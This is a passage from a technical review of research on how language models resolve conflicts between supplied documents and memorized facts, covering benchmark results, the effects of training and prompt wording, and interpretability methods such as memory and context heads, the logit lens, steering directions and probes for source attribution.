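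| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% | 34.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 63.3% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% | 83.7% |
| 2 | 0 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 91.7% |

The models mostly gave the answer that most of the passages supported. Xie and colleagues also see a strong "confirmation bias" towards memory, but the results with one passage on each side are weak evidence for it. A model with no preference would score about 50% in that case. Six of the eight models scored higher, most only slightly, and ChatGPT scored lower.

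In a smaller test, experimenters reduced the passage supporting the new answer to the answer alone, and ChatGPT chose that answer in 18.8% of cases instead of 56.7%. Cutting the passage for the remembered answer in the same way made almost no difference, probably because memory supplied the missing support. This complicates source attribution, because a document stated the remembered answer in every case and so hid the part that memory played.

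The order of the passages could matter more than their content. Llama 2 7B had a memorization ratio of 33.3% when the passage supporting its remembered answer came first and 82.8% when it came last. The order hardly affected GPT-4. These models date from 2023, so the exact figures are out of date.

Wu and colleagues added four more documents on similar subjects. When GPT-4o knew the right answer and one document was wrong, it followed that document in 38.3% of cases, down from 58.2% without the extra documents. For Claude Opus, the figure fell from 28.7% to 23.7%. But Opus also followed correct documents less often when its memory was wrong (77.8%, down from 90.1%), so the extra text partly made the relevant document less influential, whether it was right or wrong.

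### The fact

A model can only override a memory that it has, so *ClashEval* separates the questions that each model could answer correctly without a document. The first two columns of figures show results when the model was given a wrong document for one of those questions. The last column shows results when it was given a correct document for a question it had answered wrongly from memory.

| Model | Followed the wrong document | Kept its correct answer | Followed the correct document |
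|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% |

According to the paper's abstract, models override their own correct knowledge over 60% of the time, but only two of the six models did so that often. All six followed correct documents far more often than wrong ones. Part of the reason must be that many of the wrong values were absurd. Another part is the model's confidence, which Wu and colleagues measured as the probability it assigned to its answer when it had no document. For each 10-percentage-point rise in that probability, the share of replies that followed the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

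Wu and colleagues tested a system in which the model answers once with the document and once without. It ranks each answer's confidence against other answers produced the same way, and keeps the answer that ranks higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the system failed to use a correct document more often (8.5% of cases instead of 2.1%). When the system keeps the answer produced without the document, that answer certainly came from memory.

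Jeripity Venkata ran a larger set of conflict tests on newer models in 2026. The tests used 450 PopQA questions, split into three equal groups by the subject's Wikipedia page views. The "document" was one false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", placed directly before the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%.

The commercial models could answer only 46–62% of the questions without the document, so these figures, which suggest near-total deference, include many cases with no correct memory to override. The paper doesn't report separate results for the questions each model could answer from memory, but its tables allow a lower bound to be calculated. Claude failed to follow the document on only 4 of the 450 questions, and it could answer 234 without it. Even if all 4 failures were among those 234, it followed the document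 on 230 of them, or 98.3%. The last column below gives this lower bound for each model.

| Model | Correct without a document | Followed the false sentence | Followed it on known facts, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 89.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 68.8% |

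The objection is reasonable, but the commercial models still set aside answers that they could give unaided. This may not be a failing, since somebody who writes that David Nutter directed a film and then asks who directed it may well want the answer "David Nutter".

In a harder version of the test, the model first answered the question and then received the false sentence in a second message. Claude followed the false sentence 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. The lack of a breakdown by whether the model knew the fact matters more here, because the same arithmetic puts the rate on known facts between roughly 70% and 100% for these two models.

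Popularity also had an effect in this version. From the least to the most popular subjects, the rate of following the document fell from 95.3% to 71.7% for Claude, from 94.6% to 71.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 84.6% to 53.8% for Llama. Gemini's rate barely changed. (The paper's discussion gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for famous facts, but the results table lists it for obscure ones.) Xie and colleagues had seen the same tendency in GPT-4, whose memorization ratio reached 80% on the most popular questions when the passages disagreed.

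Popularity may only indicate whether the model knows the fact, and Jeripity Venkata concedes that the main analysis doesn't control for this. In the paper's only test that separates known from unknown facts, the prompt quoted the model's earlier answer ("You said …") before giving the false sentence. Llama followed the sentence on 56.6% of the facts it knew and 83.0% of those it didn't. The other four models showed no reliable difference. On known facts, Claude followed the sentence 93.2% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.2%, Gemini 96.2% and DeepSeek 77.5%.

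The idea that models are more likely to keep to memory on familiar facts goes back at least to Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), who gave models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The more often a country appeared in the training text, the more likely the models were to give its real capital. They were also more likely to give the real capital when the false one was a more familiar city. Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment with 47,299 pairs of countries and false capitals, using general word frequency as a substitute for counts in the training text. The effect of the country's frequency was clear in 17 of the 31 models but absent in several others, including Qwen3 32B, the largest model they tested.

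### The model and its training

Larger models tend to rely on memory more. Across the 31 models and six kinds of fact, Fouilhé and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.53 between model size and the share of replies that gave the remembered answer. Part of this correlation arises simply because larger models can recall more facts. With no false statement in the prompt, the smallest Pythia model completed 13% of the facts correctly and the largest completed 53%. The GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythias could not recall any of the book authors, so they had no remembered answer to give. World capitals give a fairer comparison, because nearly all models above a billion parameters can recall most of them.

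On capitals, a model's size was a poor guide to how often it kept to memory. Averaged over countries, Pythia 2.8B kept to memory in about 64% of cases, compared with 34% for the 6.9-billion-parameter version and 44% for the largest. Two 14-billion-parameter models differed even more. With the same prompts, Ministral-3 Instruct gave the real capital in about 89% of cases and Qwen3 in about 1%.

Post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, had no consistent effect either. Averaged over the six kinds of fact, it lowered reliance on memory by 12.7 points in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points in Ministral-3 Instruct. The experimenters gave all models plain text, without the markers that normally separate a user's message from the reply, and cut off each answer after ten tokens. These conditions suit raw models better than assistants, so the results may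 not carry over to normal use.

In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked in the training text for the reason models differ so much. They trained small transformers from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people, each with a birth date, a birthplace, a university and a field of study. Because they wrote all the text, they could change one property of it at a time.

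| Training text | What the model did when a document contradicted its memory |
|---|---|
| One description of each person per document | It gave the remembered fact, because it never learned to read facts from a document. |
| Two descriptions of each person, always consistent | It followed the document, even when its memory was strong. |
| Two descriptions, with 1% of the facts in the first one wrong | It followed the document early in training and memory later. |
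| The same, but with a few people mentioned very often and most rarely | It kept to memory for the frequent people and followed the document for the rare ones. |

When a document first mentions a fact, the model can predict it only from its weights. At the second mention, it can also copy the first. Training gives the model no reason to prefer memory if copying always works, but if copying is occasionally wrong, a well-learned memory is more reliable. An error rate of 1% was enough to make the model prefer memory.

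When the training data mentioned everybody equally often, memory eventually sufficed for almost every prediction, and the model lost much of its ability to use documents. It correctly answered only 31.5% of questions about new people from a document, compared with 84.0% when some people were mentioned rarely and memory was not always enough. Even then, the model sometimes gave a document's version of a fact about a rarely mentioned person when it could recall the fact correctly without the document.

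These were tiny models in an artificial world, but saved versions of Pythia and Olmo from different points in training show a similar shift from favouring the context to relying more on memory. The result also fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that T5 relied more on memory after training on worse passages.

Later training can reverse the preference. Pythia 6.9B gave the remembered answer in 86.8% of conflicts before instruction tuning (training on examples of instructions and good responses) and in 18.3% afterwards. For Olmo 7B the figure fell from 55.1% to 21.4%. Kim and colleagues think this is because instruction data rewards answers that stick to the supplied text. In their artificial setting, briefly training models further on unreliable documents made them rely more on memory again, mainly for facts they were confident about. Instruction tuning doesn't always favour the document,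 as the rise in Ministral-3 Instruct shows, so its effect probably depends on what the instruction data contains.

### The wording of the prompt

Fouilhé and colleagues also varied the question while keeping the false statement the same. They compared five phrasings on all 31 models. After a false statement about a country's capital, such as "The capital of Poland is London", they either asked a question in the "Q: … A:" format or let the model complete a sentence such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Qwen3 14B gave the real capital in 0.0% of cases with the question and in 95.0% with "Of course". The main text reports this 95-point difference as the largest effect of phrasing, but the abstract gives 80 points. The paper doesn't explain the 80-point figure, though it matches a separate test on the Pythia models alone, where phrasing changed the share of in-context answers by at least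 80 points.

"Of course" arguably suggests that the writer wants common knowledge, so the model's change of answer isn't absurd. But the change casts doubt on any claim about what Qwen3 14B "prefers". It also weakens one of the exceptions to the frequency effect. With the question format, this model gave the remembered capital so rarely that the rate could hardly have differed between familiar and unfamiliar countries. A frequency effect might well appear with another phrasing.

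Instructing a model to rely on the document makes it more likely to do so. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 with a strict prompt, which told it to use only the document, and a loose one, which invited it to use its own judgement. With the loose prompt, GPT-4 followed the document less often, and whether it did so depended more on its confidence in its own answer.

Jeripity Venkata found that the form of the conversation also affects whether a model follows the document. The table shows how often each model followed the false sentence when the prompt contained nothing else, when the user had quoted the model's earlier answer, and when the model had given that answer in its own turn.

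| Model | False sentence alone | After "You said …" | After its own earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% |

The "You said …" test gives the model three competing sources: its memory, the user's report of what it said, and the document. The commercial models gave the user's report little weight. Jeripity Venkata suggests that they treat the report as more user text, but treat an answer in their own turn as a commitment.

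That may be right, but the prompts differ in another way. In the two-turn version, the second message begins with "New source disagrees". The other versions don't mention any disagreement, and this warning alone could easily make a model more careful. So the paper is wrong to say that only the conversation structure changed. A fair test would put the same warning in all three prompts.

DeepSeek's 53.4% also needs careful interpretation, because about a quarter of its replies in that test gave neither the document's answer nor the one from memory. Many of the replies that didn't follow the document were hedges or refusals rather than answers from memory.

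### The task

A model should follow the document for many tasks, such as summarizing a contract. For others, such as checking whether a dubious article is true, it should rely on its own knowledge. Jeripity Venkata tested both situations on 100 of the PopQA questions. One prompt told the models to use only the document. The other warned them that the document might contain errors and told them to use their own knowledge. With the first prompt, all five models followed the false sentence in essentially every reply that gave either answer. With the second, the rates were 6.1% for GPT-5.5, 7.6% for Claude, 11.8% for Gemini, 50.6% for Llama and 70.8% for DeepSeek.

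These percentages apparently leave out replies that matched neither the document nor the remembered answer. The paper states that Claude gave its remembered answer 92.4% of the time, which can't be true of all 100 questions. The paper's breakdown by popularity implies that GPT-5.5 and Claude each followed the document on 5 of the 100 questions, Gemini on 6, Llama on 41 and DeepSeek on 63. Gemini's published 11.8% would then be 6 out of 51, meaning that its other 49 replies matched neither answer. So the instruction largely stopped the commercial models from copying the document, but it didn't give them knowledge they lacked.

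Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026), in *Task Matters*, compared tasks more systematically. They began with questions that have two defensible answers. For example, one source gives fishing as the main occupation in the Indian village of Kodimunai, while another gives a range of professions. They repeatedly asked each model whether each answer was correct, and kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. They treated the accepted answer as the model's belief, whether or not it was true. Each model then received a passage that agreed with its belief, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly.

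The tasks ranged from copying out the relevant sentence to combining the passage with the model's own knowledge. Contradictions did little harm when the model only had to copy. The results for Qwen2.5 14B show what happened when it had to choose an answer from four options:

| Passage | Correct when told to use only the passage | Correct when told to use only its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the model's belief | 87.4% | 76.7% |
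| Plausible contradiction | 70.2% | 25.7% |
| Plausible contradiction with an explanation | 85.5% | 4.1% |
| Implausible contradiction | 41.6% | 48.4% |

The explanation made the passage more persuasive, which helped in one task and did great harm in the other. How much a model should trust a document can depend on what the user asked for.

GPT-5.2 behaved similarly in the task that called for its own knowledge. It was right in 89.2% of cases with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one. It did much worse than GPT-5.5 did in Jeripity Venkata's test, even though Sun and colleagues told the model to ignore everything it was given. The two tests used different models and different material. Sun and colleagues used real passages on contested questions, and a model's answer to a contested question is presumably easier to change than its answer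 about a director's name. An instruction that works against a single false sentence may still fail when the supplied text is a well-written article.

Two of the paper's supporting checks are weaker than its text suggests. Sun and colleagues repeated the analysis for three models, using only questions each model had fully mastered, and report that the pattern held. But in the task that called for the model's own knowledge, the published figures for this subset show that implausible passages did more harm than plausible ones, the reverse of the main result. They also report that the pattern stayed the same when they made the instructions stronger or weaker, but it changed for Mistral 7B. In the passage-only task, that model did better with plausible contradictions than with agreeing passages at all three instruction strengths, whereas the main results show a large effect in the opposite direction.

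Conflicts between text and memory can also distort experimental results, because researchers often use a language model to grade answers. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o and human graders to judge whether 50 answers matched the reference answer. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.90 between the human graders and 0.79 between GPT-4o and the humans. In one case, the passage recommended treating toothache at home with motor oil, and the model under test repeated this. The reference answer was that home treatment is possible, but GPT-4o marked the reply wrong because the advice was dangerous. A grader that does this would undercount answers that followed a false document.

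### Which findings recur, and which depend on one prompt?

The best-supported finding is that models are more likely to keep to a remembered answer when they have learned it well. Four different measures of this show the effect: the model's confidence in *ClashEval*, page views in PopQA, word frequency in the experiment on capitals, and the number of mentions in the artificial biographies. Kim and colleagues also produced the effect by changing the training text, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence. Most of the exceptions are models that almost always followed the document, which left few cases where the effect could appear.

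In every study that tested it, fluent, detailed support for a false answer also made models more likely to give that answer. The evidence on plausibility is slightly less consistent. Wu and colleagues found that models resisted larger errors more. Sun and colleagues found that when models should have ignored a passage, plausible passages were mostly more distracting. When models should have relied on the passage, plausibility helped some models but not others.

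The other results are much harder to generalise. Unrelated filler text, instruction tuning and the order of passages all had large effects, but the direction depended on the model. An earlier commitment also appeared to have an effect, but the evidence comes from one pair of prompts that also differ in another way. Above all, no study gives a general rate at which a model follows documents. GPT-5.5, for example, followed the false sentence about 98% of the time with one prompt and about 6% with another. The prompts in these experiments also rarely resemble those of a real product.

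Even the reliable tendencies aren't enough to determine where a single answer came from. Suppose we know that Llama 4 Maverick can name a film's director unaided, and that it has been given a false name. In the "You said …" test, it followed the document on 56.6% of such facts, so we could predict which name it would give little better than chance.

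## Where inside the model do the two sources show?

Researchers who have a model's weights can look for an answer's source in the computation that produced it. Much of this work uses short prompts that contradict what the model has memorized. For example, *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) uses the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" with small open models. Researchers then compare what happens inside the model when it answers "London", as in the prompt, with what happens when it answers "Warsaw" from memory.

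### How "London" and "Warsaw" reach the answer

The model predicts the first word of its answer at the last position in the prompt, after "A:". Attention heads have to carry "London" there from the first sentence. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes the best-known copying mechanism, which uses two heads in different layers. The first head adds to each token a record of the token before it. The second head finds an earlier token whose record matches the current token, and copies that earlier token. If "A B" occurred earlier and the text has reached "A" again, the heads raise the probability of "B".

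The model needs an extra step to answer the Poland prompt, because the last position holds a colon, which contains no information about Poland. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced this step in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019. They blocked the last position from attending to one part of the prompt at a time, over nine neighbouring layers, and recorded how the probability of the answer changed. Blocking the question's relation ("capital") had an effect in the early to middle layers, and blocking its subject ("Poland") had an effect a little later. Blocking the prompt's first sentence had an effect only in the middle to late layers.

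The remembered answer takes a similar route. Jin and colleagues found that setting the output of early feed-forward layers to zero had a large effect on the answer, while doing the same to late ones had little or none. They suggest that early feed-forward layers add information from the weights to the hidden state at a word such as "Poland", and that later attention heads carry "Warsaw" from there to the last position. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes this recall as a sum of contributions from several sources. Some heads attend to the subject and add many facts about it, others attend to the relation and add many possible answers of the right kind, and a third group does both. The correct answer scores highest because the contributions overlap on it. Heads that promote capitals in general would presumably raise "London" as well as "Warsaw".

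Both the document's answer and the remembered answer arrive through attention, and the remembered one can come from a word in the document. When GPT-2 XL read a sentence giving a false capital for a country but answered from memory, blocking attention to the false capital made its answer more likely, while blocking attention to the country's name made it less likely. Jin and colleagues conclude that the last position draws stored knowledge partly from the country's name in the document. A tool that measured only how strongly the model attended to the document would mistake some of this stored knowledge for information from the document.

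Copying heads don't fully explain when a model follows the prompt. When Fouilhé and colleagues placed unrelated filler text after the false sentence, Pythia 2.8B favoured the false capital in 92.5% of cases. When they moved the filler in front of the false sentence, the share fell to 40.7%. The move put the false sentence right beside the question, so it should have increased copying if copying heads simply favoured recent text.

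### Reading the answer before the last layer

Normally a model converts only its last hidden state into word probabilities. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies the same conversion to the hidden states of earlier layers:

P*ₗ* = softmax(U · norm(h*ₗ*)),

where h*ₗ* is the hidden state at the last position after layer *l*, norm is the model's final rescaling step, and U is the matrix that holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The result is roughly what the model would predict if the network ended at layer *l*.

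Fouilhé and colleagues used the lens on the world-capitals prompts in all 31 of their models. At each layer they computed

Δ*ₗ* = log P*ₗ*(London) − log P*ₗ*(Warsaw),

using the first token of each city's name, and averaged it over 500 prompts for each version of the prompt. A positive value means that the false capital is ahead. In every model family, the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network. An earlier measurement by Jin and colleagues points the same way. In GPT-2 XL, the output of an attention block matched the final answer mainly from layer 24 onwards, and far more often than the output of a feed-forward layer did.

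The model could have fixed the choice at an earlier layer than the lens shows, because the lens detects only information that is already in the form the last layer uses. The curves are also averages over many prompts, so they may hide individual cases where the answers separate early, late or hardly at all.

### Memory heads and context heads

To show that a component affects the answer, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes. They can set the component's output to zero, scale it up or down, or record it on one prompt and insert it while the model processes another. Careful researchers do the same to randomly chosen components for comparison, because almost any large enough disturbance will change some answers.

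Yu and colleagues first measured which answer each head promotes. They calculated a head's direct contribution to the gap between the two answers as

d = (u_Warsaw − u_London) · o,

where o is what the head adds to the residual stream and the two u's are the rows of U for the two cities. If d is positive, the head favours "Warsaw". In Pythia 1.4B, which has 384 heads, some heads consistently favoured the remembered capital and others the one in the prompt. Yu and colleagues called them memory heads and in-context heads.

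They then scaled the signals from the strongest candidate heads. Multiplying the signal from one memory head by −0.7 raised the share of answers that gave the false capital from 26% to 86.2% and lowered the share that gave the real one from 43% to 4%, across all 62,992 combinations of country and false capital. How often a country appears in the training text normally has a clear effect on this model's answers, but that effect also disappeared.

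This is a large effect for one head out of 384, but multiplying by −0.7 reverses the head's contribution rather than just switching it off, so the head makes "Warsaw" less likely. The experiment therefore shows that this head can override the remembered answer, but not that it normally determines the choice. Amplifying the same head had a much smaller effect, raising the share of real capitals only from 43% to 50%.

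The name "memory head" was also too general. When Yu and colleagues translated the head's weights into words, they found mostly geographical terms. On CounterFact, which covers many kinds of facts, the same interventions made both remembered and in-context answers less frequent and invalid answers more frequent.

Jin and colleagues searched for such heads by transplanting activity, a method known as path patching. For each head, they took three steps:

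1. They ran the model on the conflict prompt and recorded the output of every head.
2. They ran it again with a placeholder instead of the false capital, and recorded the outputs again.
3. They repeated the first run with one head's output taken from the second run and all other heads fixed at their original values.

An attention head's score is the change in the gap between the probabilities of the remembered and in-context answers. Averaged over eight models with up to 13 billion parameters, switching off the heads that favoured the context raised the share of remembered answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and switching off the heads that favoured memory raised the share of in-context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%.

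The heads were chosen using only facts about capital cities, and they worked less consistently on other facts. For questions about which continent something is on, the share of answers from memory rose from 30.9% to 90.5% in Llama 2 7B but only from 41.5% to 53.1% in GPT-2 XL. On Natural Questions with five retrieved passages, recall of the correct answer improved by an average of 6.2%. Results on the controlled prompts evidently overstate how well the intervention works with ordinary retrieved text.

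### Heads that change roles

Jin and colleagues suggested that memory heads and context heads may have mutually exclusive roles in a conflict. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested this idea in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* by giving Gemma, a small Google model with 26 layers, either a single false sentence or a coherent paragraph supporting the false answer. With the single sentence, they identified the four heads that looked most like memory heads, because switching them off raised the probability of the false answer most. They then switched off the same heads with the paragraph. The table shows the resulting changes in probability.

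| Head switched off | False answer, one sentence | Remembered answer, one sentence | False answer, paragraph | Remembered answer, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

The last two heads behaved like memory heads when given the sentence and like context heads when given the paragraph. Li and colleagues attribute this to the input each head receives from earlier layers, which differs between the two prompts. They describe the two kinds of information as in "superposition" in the same heads.

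The same dependence explains why useful interventions can interfere with each other. With the false paragraph, the remembered answer had a probability of 0.03. Switching off the component whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12. Switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14.

Li and colleagues also show mathematically how one head could hold both signals. They consider a model with two layers and one head in each, which learns to recall facts about a subject and to copy a word from earlier in the text. A single second-layer head can do both jobs. The strength of its attention to the word to be copied depends on a constant C₁, and that of its attention to the subject on C₂. Two further constants, C₃ and C₄, set how strongly it then promotes the copied word and the remembered fact. In a conflict, the model gives the remembered fact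 if

exp(C₁) × C₃ < exp(C₂) × C₄,

and otherwise copies. Copying also requires the first-layer head, so if an experimenter switches that head off, the second one becomes a pure memory head although its own weights haven't changed. This model is far simpler than a real transformer and lacks feed-forward layers. It proves that shared heads are possible, and the measurements on Gemma are the better evidence that they exist.

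Li and colleagues propose an intervention, Just Run Twice (JUICE), that tries to avoid both problems. Using only four examples, it selects about five heads whose scaling helps, or at least does no harm, with every kind of prompt. It then runs the model on the prompt without changes and saves these heads' outputs, because changing early heads would alter what later ones produce. On a second run, it adds scaled copies of the saved outputs.

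Here are the results for Gemma when the aim was to give the true answer from memory, averaged over six kinds of facts:

| Method | Correct with no false text | Correct with a false sentence | Correct with a false paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to use memory | 78.1% | 29.6% | 10.5% |
| Switching off heads, as Jin and colleagues did | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
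| JUICE with one run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| JUICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

Switching off the context heads reduced accuracy from 78.1% to 61.2% even when the prompt contained no false text for them to copy. On questions about who wrote particular books, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 33.3%. The heads must therefore have been helping the model to recall or process something. Two other models showed little or no such damage on average, so the overlap between the two roles probably varies by model.

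JUICE was less successful at making models follow full passages. On Natural Questions passages with substituted answers, it raised the share of replies that gave the substitute from 38.7% to 58.4% in the best of the three models and from 18.5% to 35.3% in the worst. It also only steers the model and doesn't estimate where an unsteered answer came from.

### An attempt to trace the source

Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate this in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, using instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Their method starts from the score of the model's answer and works backwards through the network, dividing the score among the components that contributed to it. They compared each attention head's share when the model gave the substituted answer from an edited Natural Questions passage with its share when the model answered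 correctly without a passage. They ranked the heads by how much larger the first share was than the second, and called the top 100 in-context heads and the bottom 100 parametric heads.

Switching off 20 heads of the relevant kind lowered recall by 14–64%, depending on the test, while switching off random heads had hardly any effect. The same heads also mattered on TriviaQA, which Kahardipraja and colleagues hadn't used to select them. The separation was only partial. With the parametric heads off, the models could still answer from a passage almost as well, but switching off the in-context heads also made them worse at answering without a passage. One reason is that some in-context heads process the question. Kahardipraja and colleagues distinguish these task heads, which are most active in the middle layers, from retrieval heads, which copy the answer in later layers.

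The researchers tested these labels by changing what the heads did. They recorded the output of parametric heads on "Albert Einstein was born on" and inserted it into a question about Mike Tyson's occupation, and the model answered "physicist". Insertions like this produced the first person's details in 35–44% of cases, compared with 7–13% for random heads. To test retrieval heads, the researchers hid the title of a poem in a biography and forced the heads to attend to it. The models wrote out the title in 87–97% of cases. The heads can therefore copy almost anything, but the researchers had multiplied some attention scores by 1,000, so the result doesn't show how much the heads normally copy.

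For the source test, they used 30 or 40 retrieval heads per model. For each candidate token *t*, they measured how strongly each head *i* promotes it, s*ᵢ*(*t*), by applying the logit lens to the head's output. A simple classifier then computes

S(*t*) = Σ*ᵢ* w*ᵢ* s*ᵢ*(*t*),

with weights w*ᵢ* learned from examples, and attributes the token to the context if S(*t*) exceeds a threshold. In an illustration with a document about Meta's Llama models, the question was "Where does llama originate from?". The classifier attributed "Meta" to the document and "South America" to memory.

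The classifier's area under the ROC curve was 94–98%. This is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen context token higher than a randomly chosen memory token, so guessing would give 50%. The same heads' attention also pointed to the exact position of the copied answer in 97% of cases for Llama, 96% for Mistral and 84% for Gemma.

However, this was an easy test. Kahardipraja and colleagues trained and tested the classifier only on edited passages, and only where both the substituted and the remembered answer were among the model's ten most probable next tokens. Such a passage always contains the substitute and no longer contains the original, so a program that just searched the passage for the word should do about as well. The test doesn't cover the hard case for source attribution, where the document names Berlin and the model would have answered "Berlin" anyway. Kahardipraja and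 colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

### A single direction for context or memory

Even if many heads take part and some change roles, the model's overall preference may still show in one place. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for such a place in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, using prompts that state which source to use, such as "Ignore the context" or "Only listen to the context". They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on these prompts and counted a question as correct only if the model gave the right answer under each instruction.

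They then copied activity between two prompts that differed only in this instruction. Replacing the attention outputs at the last position in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer from one source to the other. When the switch was towards the document, however, the document's answer had a low probability until after layer 24. The source was apparently determined about halfway through the 32 layers, well before the answer became readable. This is consistent with the logit-lens result of Fouilhé and colleagues, but it means the layer where the answers separate may not be the layer that determines the source.

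Minder and colleagues next looked for a single direction in the hidden state after layer 16 that carries this choice. If *u* is a vector of length one in that direction, they changed the hidden state *h* to

*h*′ = *h* − (*u* · *h*)*u* + *c u*.

This removes whatever *h* contains along *u*, inserts a chosen amount *c*, and leaves the rest of *h* unchanged. Minder and colleagues used *c* = 6 for context and *c* = −6 for memory, and removed the written instruction from the prompt. The fine-tuned model was then correct under both settings for 83% of questions, compared with 95% with the written instruction. The same direction worked in the ordinary instruction-tuned version, which had not been trained on the task (73%). It failed completely in the raw version without worked examples (0%), which they attribute to the raw model's lack of training in following instructions. They found similar directions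 in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

The number *u* · *h* differs between prompts with opposite instructions, and it differs more in the versions of the model that do the task well (a correlation of 0.908). But Minder and colleagues learned the direction from those instructions, so the number may only show which source the model is set to use. A model set to follow a document could still take a particular fact from memory, for instance because the document doesn't contain it. Steering towards the context also worked better when the text stated the answer outright than when the model had to work it out, which suggests that the direction mainly controls copying.

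### From steering to measuring

The interventions leave little doubt that some heads and directions affect which answer a model gives in a constructed conflict. Using them to identify the source of an ordinary answer would require much more than these experiments provide. The conflict experiments included no interventions on models with more than 13 billion parameters, and users can't see the hidden states of a model that a company offers only through an interface.

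Researchers have also not agreed on which heads to monitor. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) compared retrieval heads with what it calls contextual heads, which control how the model distributes its attention. In Llama 3.2 3B, only five heads were in the top 20 of both kinds. Two meters, one built on each list, could give different results for the same answer.

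Retrieval heads might miss some uses of a document. They do matter for finding facts in long texts. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) reports that a version of Llama 2 began to invent answers when the experimenters switched off its top retrieval heads, but not when they switched off random other heads. *HeadMem* (2026) found a similar effect in a small test of 20 long-text episodes, where switching off 16 heads lowered a Llama model's score from 82.5 to 54.4. But these heads match words in the question to words in the text, so they miss evidence that shares no words with the question. In a chain of statements that each refer to the one before, they find the first statement but not the later ones. If a model combined several such statements into an answer, a measure based on these heads could show little use of the document even though the answer depended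 on it.

The opposite error is possible when document and memory agree. Jin and colleagues came close to testing this when they gave GPT-2 XL a true sentence about a country's capital followed by a false one. The model gave the true capital 97.6% of the time. In these cases it copied the answer from the true sentence, whereas it had drawn the answer from the country's name when the prompt contained only the false sentence. A meter that detects copying would attribute the answer to the document. That would be correct but incomplete, because Jin and colleagues used only capitals that the model could name without a document, so it might have given the same answer without the true sentence. The copying also doesn't show whether memory helped the model pick the true sentence over the false one. The true sentence always came first, so a simple preference for the first sentence could also explain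 the result.

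## Can a classifier read the source from hidden states?

Instead of choosing which attention heads to monitor, researchers can collect answers whose source they think they know and train a small classifier to tell them apart by the model's hidden states. Researchers call such a classifier a probe. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is a hidden state, *w* holds one learned weight for each number in *h*, *b* is a learned constant, and σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) turns the result into a probability. If *p* stands for the probability that an answer came from memory, a sum of 2 gives 0.88, a sum of 0 gives 0.5 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is high for the examples labelled "memory" and low for those labelled "context". The language model itself doesn't change. A linear probe can work out very little on its own,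 so a high score means that the hidden state already holds the relevant information in an easily readable form.

The difficulty is labeling the examples, because nobody can directly observe whether the model used the documents or its memory. Experimenters instead label something that they hope correlates with this. A probe learns whatever best separates the two groups of examples, so its output counts as source attribution only if the labels record which source the model used.

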